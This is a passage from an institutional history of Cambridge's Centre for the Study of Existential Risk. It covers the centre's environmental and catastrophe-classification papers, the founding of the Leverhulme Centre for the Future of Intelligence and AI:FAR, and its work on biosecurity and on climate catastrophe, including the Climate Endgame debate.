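Amano led CSER's most prominent environmental paper, published in *Nature*, which found that the success of waterbird conservation around the world depends on effective governance. He was also one of 28 authors, led by Andrew Balmford, of a 2018 paper on high-yield farming. Balmford and his colleagues compared farms by the land they used and the pollution they caused per unit of food. In data from four farm sectors, the systems that needed least land often polluted less as well, although intensive farms often look worse per hectare because they emit more greenhouse gases and lose more nutrients. They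 cautioned that the data were limited and that the benefit to wildlife usually depends on measures to stop farmland from expanding.

Currie's paper on geoengineering (deliberate attempts to alter the climate) is also from 2018. In the abstract, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk included in a report to its management board, he identifies a conflict between what makes science productive and what makes geoengineering research safe. Governing such research means going beyond science's usual boundaries, and the controls may remove the incentives that drive scientists.

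CSER later wrote a rule for a bibliography called TERRA that helps to identify which of these papers were about existential risk. To qualify, a publication must deal explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of an existential or global catastrophic risk. In CSER's example, a paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone would qualify, but one on the geological traces of a past impact would not.

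The waterbird and farming papers almost certainly do not qualify under that rule. The farming paper's abstract covers wildlife and pollution but no catastrophe. Currie's paper is borderline because it is about governing a technology that CSER considers a possible source of catastrophe, and it appeared in a special issue on catastrophic risk, but its abstract is about incentives in science. *Biological Extinction* would qualify only in part, if at all.

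The two papers that fail look like Cambridge conservation research with a CSER affiliation. The centre was based for a time at the Cambridge Conservation Initiative, and Sutherland, its adviser on horizon scanning, led a conservation group. The project's list of papers includes two of the conservation community's yearly horizon scans and a study of how language barriers hold back science. CSER's neighbours worked in conservation and had methods and data that CSER lacked.

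There is still a case for including this research. Ecosystems may collapse through the slow losses that conservationists measure, and if good government protects waterbirds, it may also help prevent worse losses. But the same argument would justify including most of environmental science, and CSER supplied one of the farming study's 28 authors.

The rule would also exclude papers in other areas. Liu and Price wrote about whether a person can assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to take it. CSER classed the paper as decision theory relevant to advanced AI, though the abstract does not mention AI. The project's list also includes a paper by Currie and Kim Sterelny defending the use of narrative in reconstructing the past. Removing only the loosely connected environmental papers from a count would therefore inflate the AI share of publications, so a fair count has to apply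 the same test to AI and philosophy papers.

People outside CSER wrote several papers that did deal directly with environmental catastrophe. Currie's special issue of the journal *Futures* grew largely out of CSER's first conference, held in December 2016. CSER researchers wrote three of the issue's fifteen papers. Outside authors wrote the papers on whether ecosystem collapse could be an existential risk, on reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere, and on preventing supervolcanic eruptions.

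### Tools for studying any catastrophe

The special issue also contained the programme's most influential theoretical paper, *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues. It proposed sorting disasters by three conditions: damage to a critical system, worldwide spread and a failure of prevention. CSER later used a disease to illustrate these conditions for Parliament. Five of the paper's six authors were natural scientists, philosophers of science or risk analysts, and the sixth was a lawyer.

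The scheme helps researchers see where different risks overlap. A nuclear war and a huge volcanic eruption are unrelated hazards, but both could darken the sky and ruin harvests, so a plan for feeding people without sunlight would help with either. Somebody who studied only weapons or only volcanoes might not think the plan worthwhile. The scheme can also reveal gaps in research, such as a critical system that nobody has examined. It does not give probabilities, so a centre cannot use it to decide whether AI deserves more attention than disease. The editors of a 2024 anthology reprinted *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* and noted that it had provided a framework for much of CSER's research.

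TERRA, short for The Existential Risk Research Assessment, was designed to find relevant research, which is scattered across many disciplines and too extensive for anyone to read in full. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes how 51 volunteers and colleagues judged the relevance of 10,001 publications from their titles and abstracts, as researchers do in the first stage of a systematic review. The team then trained a neural network on these judgements. Every month the network identifies new publications that are likely to be relevant, and people check the results.

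The network's recall is the percentage of relevant papers that it finds, and its precision is the percentage of its selections that are relevant. Raising one usually lowers the other. CSER's *Key concepts* describes three versions of the network, with target recall of 50%, 75% and 95%. If 200 relevant papers came out in a year, the 95% version should miss about ten and the 50% version about a hundred, but users of the 95% version would have to discard many more irrelevant papers. The volunteers' judgements of relevance also limit the network's accuracy, because it learns any mistakes they shared.

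Shackelford and his co-authors submitted the paper in February 2019, a few months after the project's official end, and it came out that December. The project's horizon-scanning work also continued, and in late 2018 CSER hired Luke Kemp, who had a background in climate policy, for that strand.

Individual researchers produced much of the remaining output, on the subjects they had been hired to study. Currie argued that science does not reward the kind of creativity that existential risk research needs. Weitzdörfer and Elisa Hörhager compared the aftermath of China's 2008 earthquake with that of Japan's 2011 earthquake, tsunami and reactor meltdown, and found that both governments had used the distinction between natural and man-made disasters to avoid responsibility. Rhodes later edited a book on the whole project. CSER's *New Book* describes the project as partly an exercise in "academic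 engineering", which seems fair given how much of its effort went into methods and bringing people together.

### Almost nothing on nuclear weapons

CSER named nuclear war first among the man-made risks the project was about, but hired nobody to study it. In 2016 the centre was supporting one outside candidate's application for a fellowship on nuclear disarmament, and said it would welcome people with expertise in nuclear risk.

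CSER's report for the middle months of 2018 lists twelve papers by its researchers and the rest of the *Futures* special issue, and none is about nuclear weapons. The closest in subject are a paper by outside authors on the ban on chemical weapons and Weitzdörfer's work on the reactor accident in Japan. The project's own list includes a video lecture by Rachel Bronson on the Doomsday Clock, which symbolises how close the world is to catastrophe, but no nuclear research paper.

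In September 2018, the project's last month, Avin led a workshop called "Plutonium, Silicon and Carbon" for specialists in nuclear security, AI and cybersecurity. It examined how hackers might interfere with nuclear weapons systems as machine learning improved. AI was therefore part of the reason CSER eventually turned to nuclear weapons, the oldest of its four risks. A public lecture on North Korea's nuclear policy followed the workshop.

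## 2015 to 2022: AI research gets a centre of its own

CSER held its first event devoted to AI in January 2015, eight months before its first postdoctoral researcher arrived. The event was a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, organised with the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank founded the year before. According to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, Tallinn paid for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Tallinn, the institute and CSER together as sources of money and organisational help. CSER was still short of money, so most of the funding probably came from Tallinn.

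The organisers wanted people who were building AI to talk frankly with economists, lawyers and those who feared the technology. They kept journalists out and let nobody repeat a talk without the speaker's permission. The three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, helped to plan the programme, which covered topics from unemployment and the law to the arrival of human-level AI. Tallinn spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", alongside Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk, who was one of CSER's advisers. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also attended.

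An open letter followed within days, recommending research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which it explained as getting AI systems to do what people want. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduces the text, which mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, and thousands did so later. All three of CSER's founders signed, including Rees, who two years earlier had considered rogue computer networks the least probable danger on his list. The wording was mild enough for someone with his doubts to sign, and it helped Price's campaign to make the subject respectable.

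Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, which the Future of Life Institute distributed with further funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. The largest grant in the first round, in July 2015, went to the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint Oxford-Cambridge venture. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) puts it at £1 million, and Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016) puts it at $1.5 million, about the same at that summer's exchange rate. The applicants proposed to work out policies for AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields, and to do so before anyone built such a system. They pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that policy on nuclear fission had often come after the technology.

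Bostrom directed the new venture and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped lead it. It seems to have been mainly an Oxford operation, since Bostrom said the grant would let Oxford build the largest group of its kind in the world. Still, it meant that CSER already had a partner for long-term AI policy when its first researchers started work that autumn.

### One bid per university

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, opened a competition for new research centres around the time of the Puerto Rico conference. It offered each winner up to £10 million over ten years and asked for original, even "disruptive", work on a topic important to society. The terms in the trust's *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) did not specify a subject and allowed each university to lead only one bid.

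Cambridge used its bid to propose an AI centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price developed the proposal at CSER with help from CRASSH, CSER's original host. On 3 December 2015 the university announced that its bid had won and that Price would direct the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). According to St John's College's *Johnian to head-up pioneering new research centre*, his deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning.

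The trust would also have considered an environmental bid, since one of the other three winners was a Sheffield centre on climate change mitigation. The Cambridge applicants therefore chose AI themselves, although they may well have guessed that it would appeal to a funder looking for bold ideas in 2015. Once awarded, the money was tied to that subject. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) described CFI's task as developing a new field of research on the "long-term impacts" of AI.

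The bid also drew on people CSER already knew. CFI had branches at three other universities, led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Shanahan was an adviser to CSER, and Bostrom and Russell had gone to Berlin with its delegation in 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in CSER's *New Leverhulme Centre on the future of AI* (2015) that CFI would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda", the research priorities from the conference.

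The grant provided £10 million over ten years for work at four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to pay for at least ten postdoctoral posts, and he was looking for matching funds to add more. He thought the length of the grant was especially valuable because it would let good researchers plan a career in the field. CSER could offer nothing comparable, as its own grants were due to run out in September 2018.

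CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by Stephen Hawking, who said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

### How CFI's remit differed from CSER's

Ó hÉigeartaigh described CFI's remit as "slightly broader" than CSER's work on AI, which focused on catastrophes and superintelligence. *Ambitious new centre launches at University of Cambridge* (Arnstein, 2016) called CFI the first centre to examine both the short-term and long-term risks and benefits of AI.

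The early projects support the more ambitious description. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists one on the "value alignment problem", the difficulty of getting a machine to pursue the goals its makers intend, which was clearly within CSER's interests. It also lists projects on the regulation of autonomous weapons, the different kinds of intelligence and whether an AI system could count as a person. Arnstein adds the transparency of algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy.

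The remits of CSER and CFI overlap on the long-term dangers of AI, where CSER's work began. CFI would naturally study bank software that unfairly turns down loan applicants for reasons nobody can work out, but a CSER researcher would have to explain how such software could contribute to a global disaster. An engineered virus would interest CSER whether or not its makers had used AI, but it would interest CFI only if they had.

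CFI's focus seems to have moved away from that overlap. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, a later account of CFI's influence, singles out the dangers of opaque algorithms and damage to democracy. It also credits CFI with getting AI governance into the remit of the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. An official from the department responsible confirmed that Stephen Cave, a philosopher at CFI, had heavily shaped that body's early programme.

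### What moved and what stayed

CSER seems to have given up little to CFI, which it described to supporters in August 2016 as a major side project it had "spun off". Price took on CFI while continuing to direct CSER's main research project until September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on as CSER's executive director, and CFI recruited its own. The announcements of 2015 and 2016 do not mention any CSER researcher who left for CFI, and the Leverhulme money was new, so it took nothing from CSER's budget.

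The expected growth in AI research moved to CFI, which planned to hire five postdoctoral researchers in Cambridge to work on technical AI safety, forecasting the course of AI research ("roadmapping"), policy and philosophy. At the time, CSER had one researcher working mainly on AI, Yang Liu. CSER expected to develop further AI safety projects "under the CFI umbrella" and perhaps to raise money for them there.

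In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh announced that CSER would hire a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy the following spring. By August 2016 he was saying only that it might hire someone for AI policy or for roadmapping, if it found a suitable candidate. Perhaps nobody suitable had applied, but CFI was by then about to advertise very similar jobs, which gave CSER less reason to fill its own.

The AI research that stayed at CSER began with Liu and Price's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. They ran a series of workshops on how decision theory could help make AI safer, including one in Munich in 2018 and another in Canberra in 2019. CSER also had a working group on milestones in AI. For the coming year, it planned research on technical safety, AI strategy and autonomous weapons, with partners including CFI for technical safety, the Strategic AI Research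 Centre for strategy, and a Cambridge law centre for weapons.

After that, CSER's AI research grew mostly because people it had taken on for other reasons turned to the subject. Shahar Avin had joined CSER to classify catastrophes of every kind, but by 2018 most of his public engagements were about AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh has a doctorate in genomics. Haydn Belfield, who managed academic projects, became one of CSER's main authors on AI policy. Luke Kemp, whom CSER had hired for horizon scanning, joined Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zoe Cremer, a visiting student at CFI, in advising a United Nations panel on the international governance of AI. The panel highlighted five of more than 150 submissions, including their paper.

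Few researchers formally held posts at both centres. The clearest case is Jess Whittlestone, a postdoctoral researcher at CFI who also joined CSER in early 2019 for a project combining foresight with AI policy and ethics. Informal collaboration was much more common. Cremer, for instance, was based at CFI but regularly attended CSER's research meetings, and the two centres ran joint workshops for the government of Singapore.

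### AI:FAR, the joint programme

In April 2019 Catherine Rhodes replaced Ó hÉigeartaigh as CSER's executive director. He became co-director and took charge of AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint programme of CSER and CFI. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes presented the change as a restructuring for a larger research portfolio, after CSER had secured funding until 2024. Rhodes was to lead a similar collaboration on biosecurity with St Catharine's College.

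AI:FAR set out to identify which developments in AI might have extreme or lasting effects on society, to find measures that would help across a range of possible futures, and to get governments and companies to adopt them. These aims were close to CSER's original interest in AI, though AI:FAR's name does not mention risk. AI:FAR also brought that interest into CFI, where other researchers were studying topics such as animal intelligence and how people tell stories about machines.

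It is often unclear which centre should get credit for a paper. AI:FAR's *Research themes* lists papers by author and does not divide them between CSER and CFI. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *AI*, a description of the programme by another Cambridge network, includes research on malicious uses of AI in the group's past work. This apparently refers to the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which predates the programme and which the University of Cambridge credits to CSER.

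Anyone who adds up the two centres' achievements will also count some events twice. In May 2018 Cambridge researchers led one of the four tracks of the AI for Good Summit, a United Nations meeting. CSER (2018) reported that a joint team from the two centres had led it, but the university's account of CFI's influence mentions only members of CFI.

### Governance, misuse and measurement

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was the best known of these publications. Avin and Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were its joint lead authors. It examined how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Among other things, it recommended that researchers think about possible misuse before they publish, which was awkward in a field where researchers prided themselves on openness.

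Avin presented the report to the Cabinet Office in London, an American national laboratory and a peace research institute in Stockholm. He and Belfield also drew on it when they commented on the European Union's draft guidelines for trustworthy AI. According to CSER (2019), the final guidelines reflected their advice, though this is hard to check because the document had so many contributors.

Two shorter papers by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh show how the centres' interests overlapped. The earlier one, *An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks* (2018), distinguished the dangers of an actual race to develop AI, in which competitors might neglect safety, from the dangers of talking about one. Governments that keep hearing they are in a race may start to behave as though they are, so Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to describe the development of AI. CSER already listed a race between developers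 among its problems of accidents and misuse. They added that researchers could make such a race worse by the way they discussed it.

The other paper, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), appeared in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. People who worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worried about far more powerful future systems had formed separate camps. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake and argued that the connections between the two sets of problems deserved more attention. The argument also suited their two centres, which shared staff and a programme. CFI had promised to study both sets of problems, and CSER studied AI because of long-term concerns.

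Another group of papers, mostly written with the Valencia computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, was about how to measure AI. One of them, *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018), objected to judging systems by performance alone, without counting the data, computing power, expert knowledge and human supervision that developers use. Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their co-authors proposed counting an advance as progress if it extends the "Pareto surface", the set of systems that no other system beats on every measure.

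In a hypothetical example, an existing program scores 90% on a test after training on a million examples, and a new one scores 88% after training on a thousand. The new program ranks lower by score, but it is an advance by the paper's standard if no earlier system did as well with so little data and it uses no more of other resources. The paper's standard is more informative for anyone worried about misuse, because a system that needs fewer resources can spread to many more people.

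*The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) used two decades of papers from major AI conferences to track how the field had changed. *Mapping Intelligence*, from the same year, proposed an atlas for comparing the abilities of humans, animals and machines. It had sixteen authors, including Price, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave. Both were among the twelve papers CSER reported for the middle months of 2018, though neither is directly about a catastrophe.

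The measurement work led to attempts at early warning. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone looked for milestones that would indicate that a transformative advance in AI was near. By September 2019, Avin had run more than thirty role-playing exercises in which participants, some of them from leading AI companies, acted out how the technology might develop.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2020) was closer to practical policy. AI companies had published many statements of ethical principles, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies were following them. In it, Belfield, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues from other institutions set out technical and institutional mechanisms that would let developers make claims others could verify. Avin had helped lead a workshop on the subject in April 2019, and Belfield spent a month that summer at a leading AI company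 in San Francisco, collaborating on what was probably this report.

Technical safety research, or work on the AI systems themselves, was a smaller part of CSER's output. Its people often helped others do this research. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-organised safety workshops at the main AI conferences, including one in January 2019 that featured more than twenty papers. Future of Life Institute funding for a project on types of general AI and their risks allowed CSER to hire John Burden, a computer scientist who worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He was due to start in July 2020. His paper with Hernández-Orallo, *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, relates safety to how general, capable and controllable a system is.

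Philosophers and policy specialists could study governance, misuse and measurement without training large models of their own. All of the papers described here came before the general-purpose chatbots that reached the public at the end of 2022. AI:FAR has since concentrated on such systems and the companies that develop them.

### Did the spin-off relieve CSER of AI?

The creation of CFI may have let CSER leave AI to the new centre and study other risks, or it may have expanded the founders' interest in AI under a second name. Both readings are inferences from what the centres did, since CSER does not argue for either in its own reports.

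The best evidence that CFI relieved CSER of some AI work is in CSER's hiring. CSER's reports from late 2018 to early 2020 identify eleven new postdoctoral posts by subject or appointee. Only two, Whittlestone's and Burden's, were mainly for AI. The others covered subjects including biological risk, food security, sustainable finance, global justice and the communication of risk. The count is small and omits several posts open to any field. Still, one might have expected a centre founded largely by people worried about AI to hire more than two AI researchers out of eleven. CFI's existence is a plausible reason that it did not, especially as the AI policy post planned for 2016 had dropped out of CSER's plans just as CFI was preparing to recruit.

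The change of director also fits this reading. Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding manager, moved to an AI programme, and an expert on biotechnology took over the centre. In their letter thanking donors, they named AI only in the title of his new programme. To explain why CSER's work was urgent, they cited "unprecedented climate and biodiversity crises" and, less specifically, "powerful emerging technologies".

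Besides the new hires, existing staff kept moving towards AI. In 2020, for example, Asaf Tzachor, who had joined CSER to study food security, and Lalitha Sundaram, who worked on biological risk, wrote a paper with Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh about the ethical problems of rushing AI into use against Covid-19. CFI gave CSER's researchers colleagues, events and co-authors for AI research, and it probably drew some of them further into the subject.

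CSER does not seem to have intended to give up AI research. In the update announcing the spin-off, it listed technical AI safety and AI strategy among its priorities for the coming year, and AI remained one of its advertised research areas. If CFI did leave CSER more room to study other risks, that was more likely a result of the arrangement than its purpose.

The evidence that AI research grew is much stronger for Cambridge as a whole. The university went from one postdoctoral researcher working mainly on AI risk to a ten-year centre with five such posts planned in Cambridge alone. CSER's staff wrote the proposal for the centre, and one of CSER's founders ran it. No similar sum went to a sister centre for biology or nuclear weapons. The founders' involvement in AI also widened. CSER (2017) reported that all three, including Rees, had given talks or joined panels that January at the sequel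 to the Puerto Rico conference in Asilomar, California.

The idea of a "second name" fits Price better than Tallinn. Price had wanted academics to take machine intelligence seriously, and CFI gave him a well-funded way to make that happen. CFI addressed some of Tallinn's concern about extinction through its work on value alignment and later through AI:FAR, but it spent much of its money on questions about present-day technology that Tallinn had not raised in the taxi in Copenhagen.

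## 2019 to 2022: pandemics, climate, volcanoes and nuclear weapons

By 2019 CSER no longer saw itself as a "start-up". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes told donors that it was now established, both in Cambridge and in global debates. This was partly because it had enough money to plan for five years, whereas its first research programme had lasted three. In early 2020 CSER was recruiting up to four researchers from any relevant field, on a grant that ran until August 2024. Applicants could propose to lead work on risks that the centre did not yet study.

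Catherine Rhodes, the new executive director, specialised in the international rules on biotechnology and biological weapons. She also led a collaboration with the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College (BioRISC), which gathers evidence on biological threats and ways to address them. BioRISC opened on 16 July 2019 with a panel discussion at the Houses of Parliament for politicians, academics and pupils from two London schools (St Catharine's College, *Biosecurity*). St Catharine's College (2021) credited it with more than 30 peer-reviewed publications.

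BioRISC was a partner for CSER's biological work, as CFI was for its AI work. "Biological security" here includes threats to crops and wildlife as well as pandemics, so some of the work is as much environmental as biological. Several of BioRISC's members were zoologists, and the head of a crop protection organisation chaired the panel in Parliament.

A biosecurity specialist ran CSER for less than three years. By December 2021, CSER was again describing Ó hÉigeartaigh as its executive director.

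### A Science of Global Risk

CSER's main project of these years, "A Science of Global Risk", ran from December 2019 to November 2022 under Martin Rees. The Templeton World Charity Foundation again provided the funding, and now called the earlier programme on extreme technological risk a pilot. According to the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, some researchers and officials specialise in climate change or nuclear war, but such risks do not arise in isolation and somebody has to study them as a class. Its examples were pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI.

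The project aimed to develop tools for forecasting global risks and modelling how they affect each other. It also aimed to write practical policy proposals with the people who would have to carry them out, and to build a community of people in government, industry and elsewhere who would use the research.

CSER hired Clarissa Rios Rojas for the policy strand. She was a molecular biologist who had worked on United Nations disarmament projects. Lara Mani joined to study which ways of communicating global risk lead people to act on it. For her doctorate in geoscience, she had developed video games about volcanic risk in the Eastern Caribbean. She also brought knowledge of volcanoes, which soon became one of CSER's research subjects.

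Two other studies from the same months show what such a science might involve. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods used to quantify existential hazards. They found no single best method, and they found that people in the field kept quoting figures from poor applications of each one. Luke Kemp and Rhodes mapped the international rules for eight hazards and two underlying drivers of risk. Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and biological and chemical warfare all had clusters of dedicated rules, though these were often of doubtful effectiveness. Kemp and Rhodes found mostly gaps for catastrophic uses of AI, asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

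### Biology before and after Covid-19

CSER was working on pandemic preparedness before Covid-19. In the summer of 2019, CSER and BioRISC asked 41 people from universities, industry and government what the British government most needed to know about biological security. The group proposed 450 questions and cut them to 80, as *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021) reports. On 21 January 2020, ten days before Britain confirmed its first cases, Rhodes and the former defence secretary Des Browne spoke at a private briefing for members of Parliament about the difficulty of getting government departments to work together against biological threats.

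The pandemic then sent CSER's staff home and forced the centre to postpone its April 2020 conference, "2020 Hindsight". Researchers wrote about Covid-19's relationship to conflict, its effect on research, and diseases that pass from animals to people. CSER also worked with the World Health Organization on a horizon scan of dual-use research. This work broadly continued the centre's earlier biological engineering scans and its work on the Biological Weapons Convention.

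The bigger change was probably in who was interested in the centre's work. At CSER's anniversary panel in December 2021, Rees said that Covid-19 had helped people to see the study of global risks as a serious subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh had met a cabinet minister and the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat that year to discuss Britain's resilience, according to CSER (2022). Rees also asked the panel to imagine how much worse the pandemic would have been if the internet had crashed, an example that helps show why the centre wanted to study risks together.

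The panel divided biological risk into natural pandemics, state weapons programmes and terrorism. Covid-19 had shown how much remained to be done about natural pandemics. The panellists noted that states had run the largest weapons programmes, and suggested that germs had limited military value because they infect friend and enemy alike. They thought experts had perhaps paid too much attention to bioterrorism over the previous twenty years.

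Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist by training, judged it very unlikely "at the moment" that a single bioterrorist could kill large numbers of people, but said this might change within ten to twenty years as synthetic biology made powerful techniques easier to use. She gave no probability. Her view still differed from the premise of CSER's first programme, whose funder had warned that new technologies might put enormous destructive power in very few hands. The panel advised working with the people developing biotechnology, and learning how they think about safety, before the techniques spread.

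### A small fish in a large pond

CSER's researchers had thought they could add little to the study of climate change, because thousands of scientists were already working on it and CSER was "a small fish in a very large pond". By the time of the panel they had changed their minds. CSER attributed their new confidence to three lines of work: how climate change contributes to existential risk, how large investors can respond to it, and how governments can limit fossil fuel production.

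Fewer people were asking how climate change might make the world less safe, by worsening other dangers and leaving societies less able to cope with them. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the panel that he preferred this question, and that it was a mistake to ask how climate change could kill everyone. Rees wanted more research on outcomes with perhaps less than a 5% chance that could be twenty times worse than the expected one. If those figures are roughly right, the unlikely outcomes account for about half of the expected harm, because a 5% chance of twenty times the harm adds about as much as the likely outcome does.

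The best-known result was *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that scientists should study whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. Kemp was the only one of the eleven authors based at CSER, but he was the lead author, and the paper is much closer to the centre's purpose than its earlier research on waterbirds and farms.

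Kemp and his co-authors defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100. On the path the world was then following, they expected warming of 2.1°C to 3.9°C. Cutting emissions would reduce the danger but not remove it, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere eventually warms the planet by 3°C, but they cite an 18% probability that the figure is above 4.5°C. Many models also leave out the gases that thawing permafrost and dying forests could release.

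They based part of their case for studying the worst outcomes on decision theory. The minimax criterion, a rule for choosing under deep uncertainty, ranks policies by their worst possible result. Suppose one policy normally leads to a loss of 2 units but could lead to a loss of 50, while another normally leads to a loss of 4 and never more than 20. The second is better under minimax, but nobody can apply the rule without some idea of how bad the worst case is. A government deciding whether to cool the planet artificially would face this problem, since a sudden interruption to the cooling could bring rapid warming.

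They gave four reasons to think that a climate catastrophe was possible:

- Changes in climate played a part in the fall of some earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars or the spread of disease.
- Food, water and financial problems could combine until many systems failed at once.
- A hotter world might be unable to recover from an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war.

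The paper cites a projection that about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today, if emissions and population growth follow a medium-high path. In the four regions that grow the most maize, the annual chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. A bad maize harvest is far less severe than the collapse of civilisation, and the paper called for research on how one might lead to the other because so little existed.

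They supported their claim of neglect with text-mining studies of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The reports mentioned warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify, and over time they had shifted towards 2°C and below. Kemp co-wrote one of these studies, so the evidence was not entirely independent. But a separate review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189, or 9%, had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict. None of the fourteen special reports the IPCC had published was on catastrophic climate change.

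Kemp and his co-authors suggested several causes. The Paris Agreement had drawn attention to warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, climate scientists were wary of sounding alarmist, and risks that spread from one system to another are harder to study than a single heatwave or flood.

Their research agenda began with the extreme states the Earth's climate might reach in the long term. It then covered how warming could cause mass death and illness, chiefly through famine, extreme weather, war and diseases carried by insects and other animals, and what makes societies fragile. The last step was to combine the results with other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". They also proposed a special IPCC report on the subject.

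They set aside the usual definition of existential risk as "deeply ambiguous", because it depends on what people value about humanity's long-term future. They instead defined global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption to systems such as food supply, within years or decades. They admitted that the threshold was partly arbitrary. Avin and his colleagues at CSER had mentioned a lower figure, 10%, to Parliament.

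### An objection and a reply

Three researchers in North America, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, objected in the same journal that October in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophe but thought they already gave it too much prominence. About half of the mentions of emissions scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts were of the most extreme ones, which many experts now considered implausible. Kemp and his co-authors had based their own map of extreme heat on a scenario with heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy.

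Burgess and colleagues thought a more plausible high-emissions path would lead to 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Economists had estimated the damage from this at about 2% to 15% of world output, and most countries would still be more than twice as rich per person as they are now. Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear can lead to bad policy. Their main example was the panic about overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

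In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that counting emissions scenarios was a poor way to measure research on catastrophe, because a study can assume very high emissions and still look only at, say, crop yields. They conceded that emissions as high as those in the disputed scenarios appeared unlikely. But temperatures could get just as high if the climate proved more sensitive than expected or emissions continued for longer.

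They also argued that a catastrophe could arise at any of five points: emissions, the Earth's response, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each had an independent 99% chance of going well, the chance that at least one would go badly would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. But the 99% is an assumption, and with 99.9% at each point the chance falls to 0.5%. The example shows how small risks add up, but it gives little indication of how large this one is.

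The two sides were partly discussing different things. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios*, the climate scientist Nigel Arnell thought there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and his co-authors recognised. But he agreed that those studies had concentrated on direct impacts and neglected the crises that might follow. Burgess and his colleagues have the stronger argument about emissions, but the range of warming they considered plausible extends to 3.5°C, half a degree above the threshold for extreme warming in *Climate Endgame*.

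### Investors and oil fields

CSER's other climate work was much more practical. Ellen Quigley studied what large investors could do about climate change, starting from the idea of a "universal owner", an investor such as a pension fund that is so big it holds a share of almost the whole economy. If one of its companies profits from pollution that damages the others, the fund bears much of the cost, and selling the polluter's shares does not protect the rest of its portfolio. It therefore has a financial reason to press for lower emissions across the economy.

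Shortly before the COP26 climate conference in 2021, CSER and Jesus College brought together investment managers responsible for billions of dollars. The meeting led to the "Cambridge Principles" on how such investors should use their influence to reduce systemic risks.

Natalie Jones worked on fossil fuel supply. She was one of eleven authors of a chapter in *The Production Gap* (2019), a report on the difference between the amount of coal, oil and gas that governments plan to produce and the amount compatible with their climate goals. The chapter recommended limits on new exploration and an end to producer subsidies. It noted that Belize, Costa Rica, Denmark, France and New Zealand had already banned some or all oil and gas exploration.

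The chapter's abstract is about climate policy in general and does not mention catastrophe, so it would probably fail the test for existential risk research that CSER wrote for its bibliography. Quigley's work is more clearly connected to existential risk, because CSER asked investors at its summit to consider global catastrophic risks directly.

### Moderate eruptions in bad places

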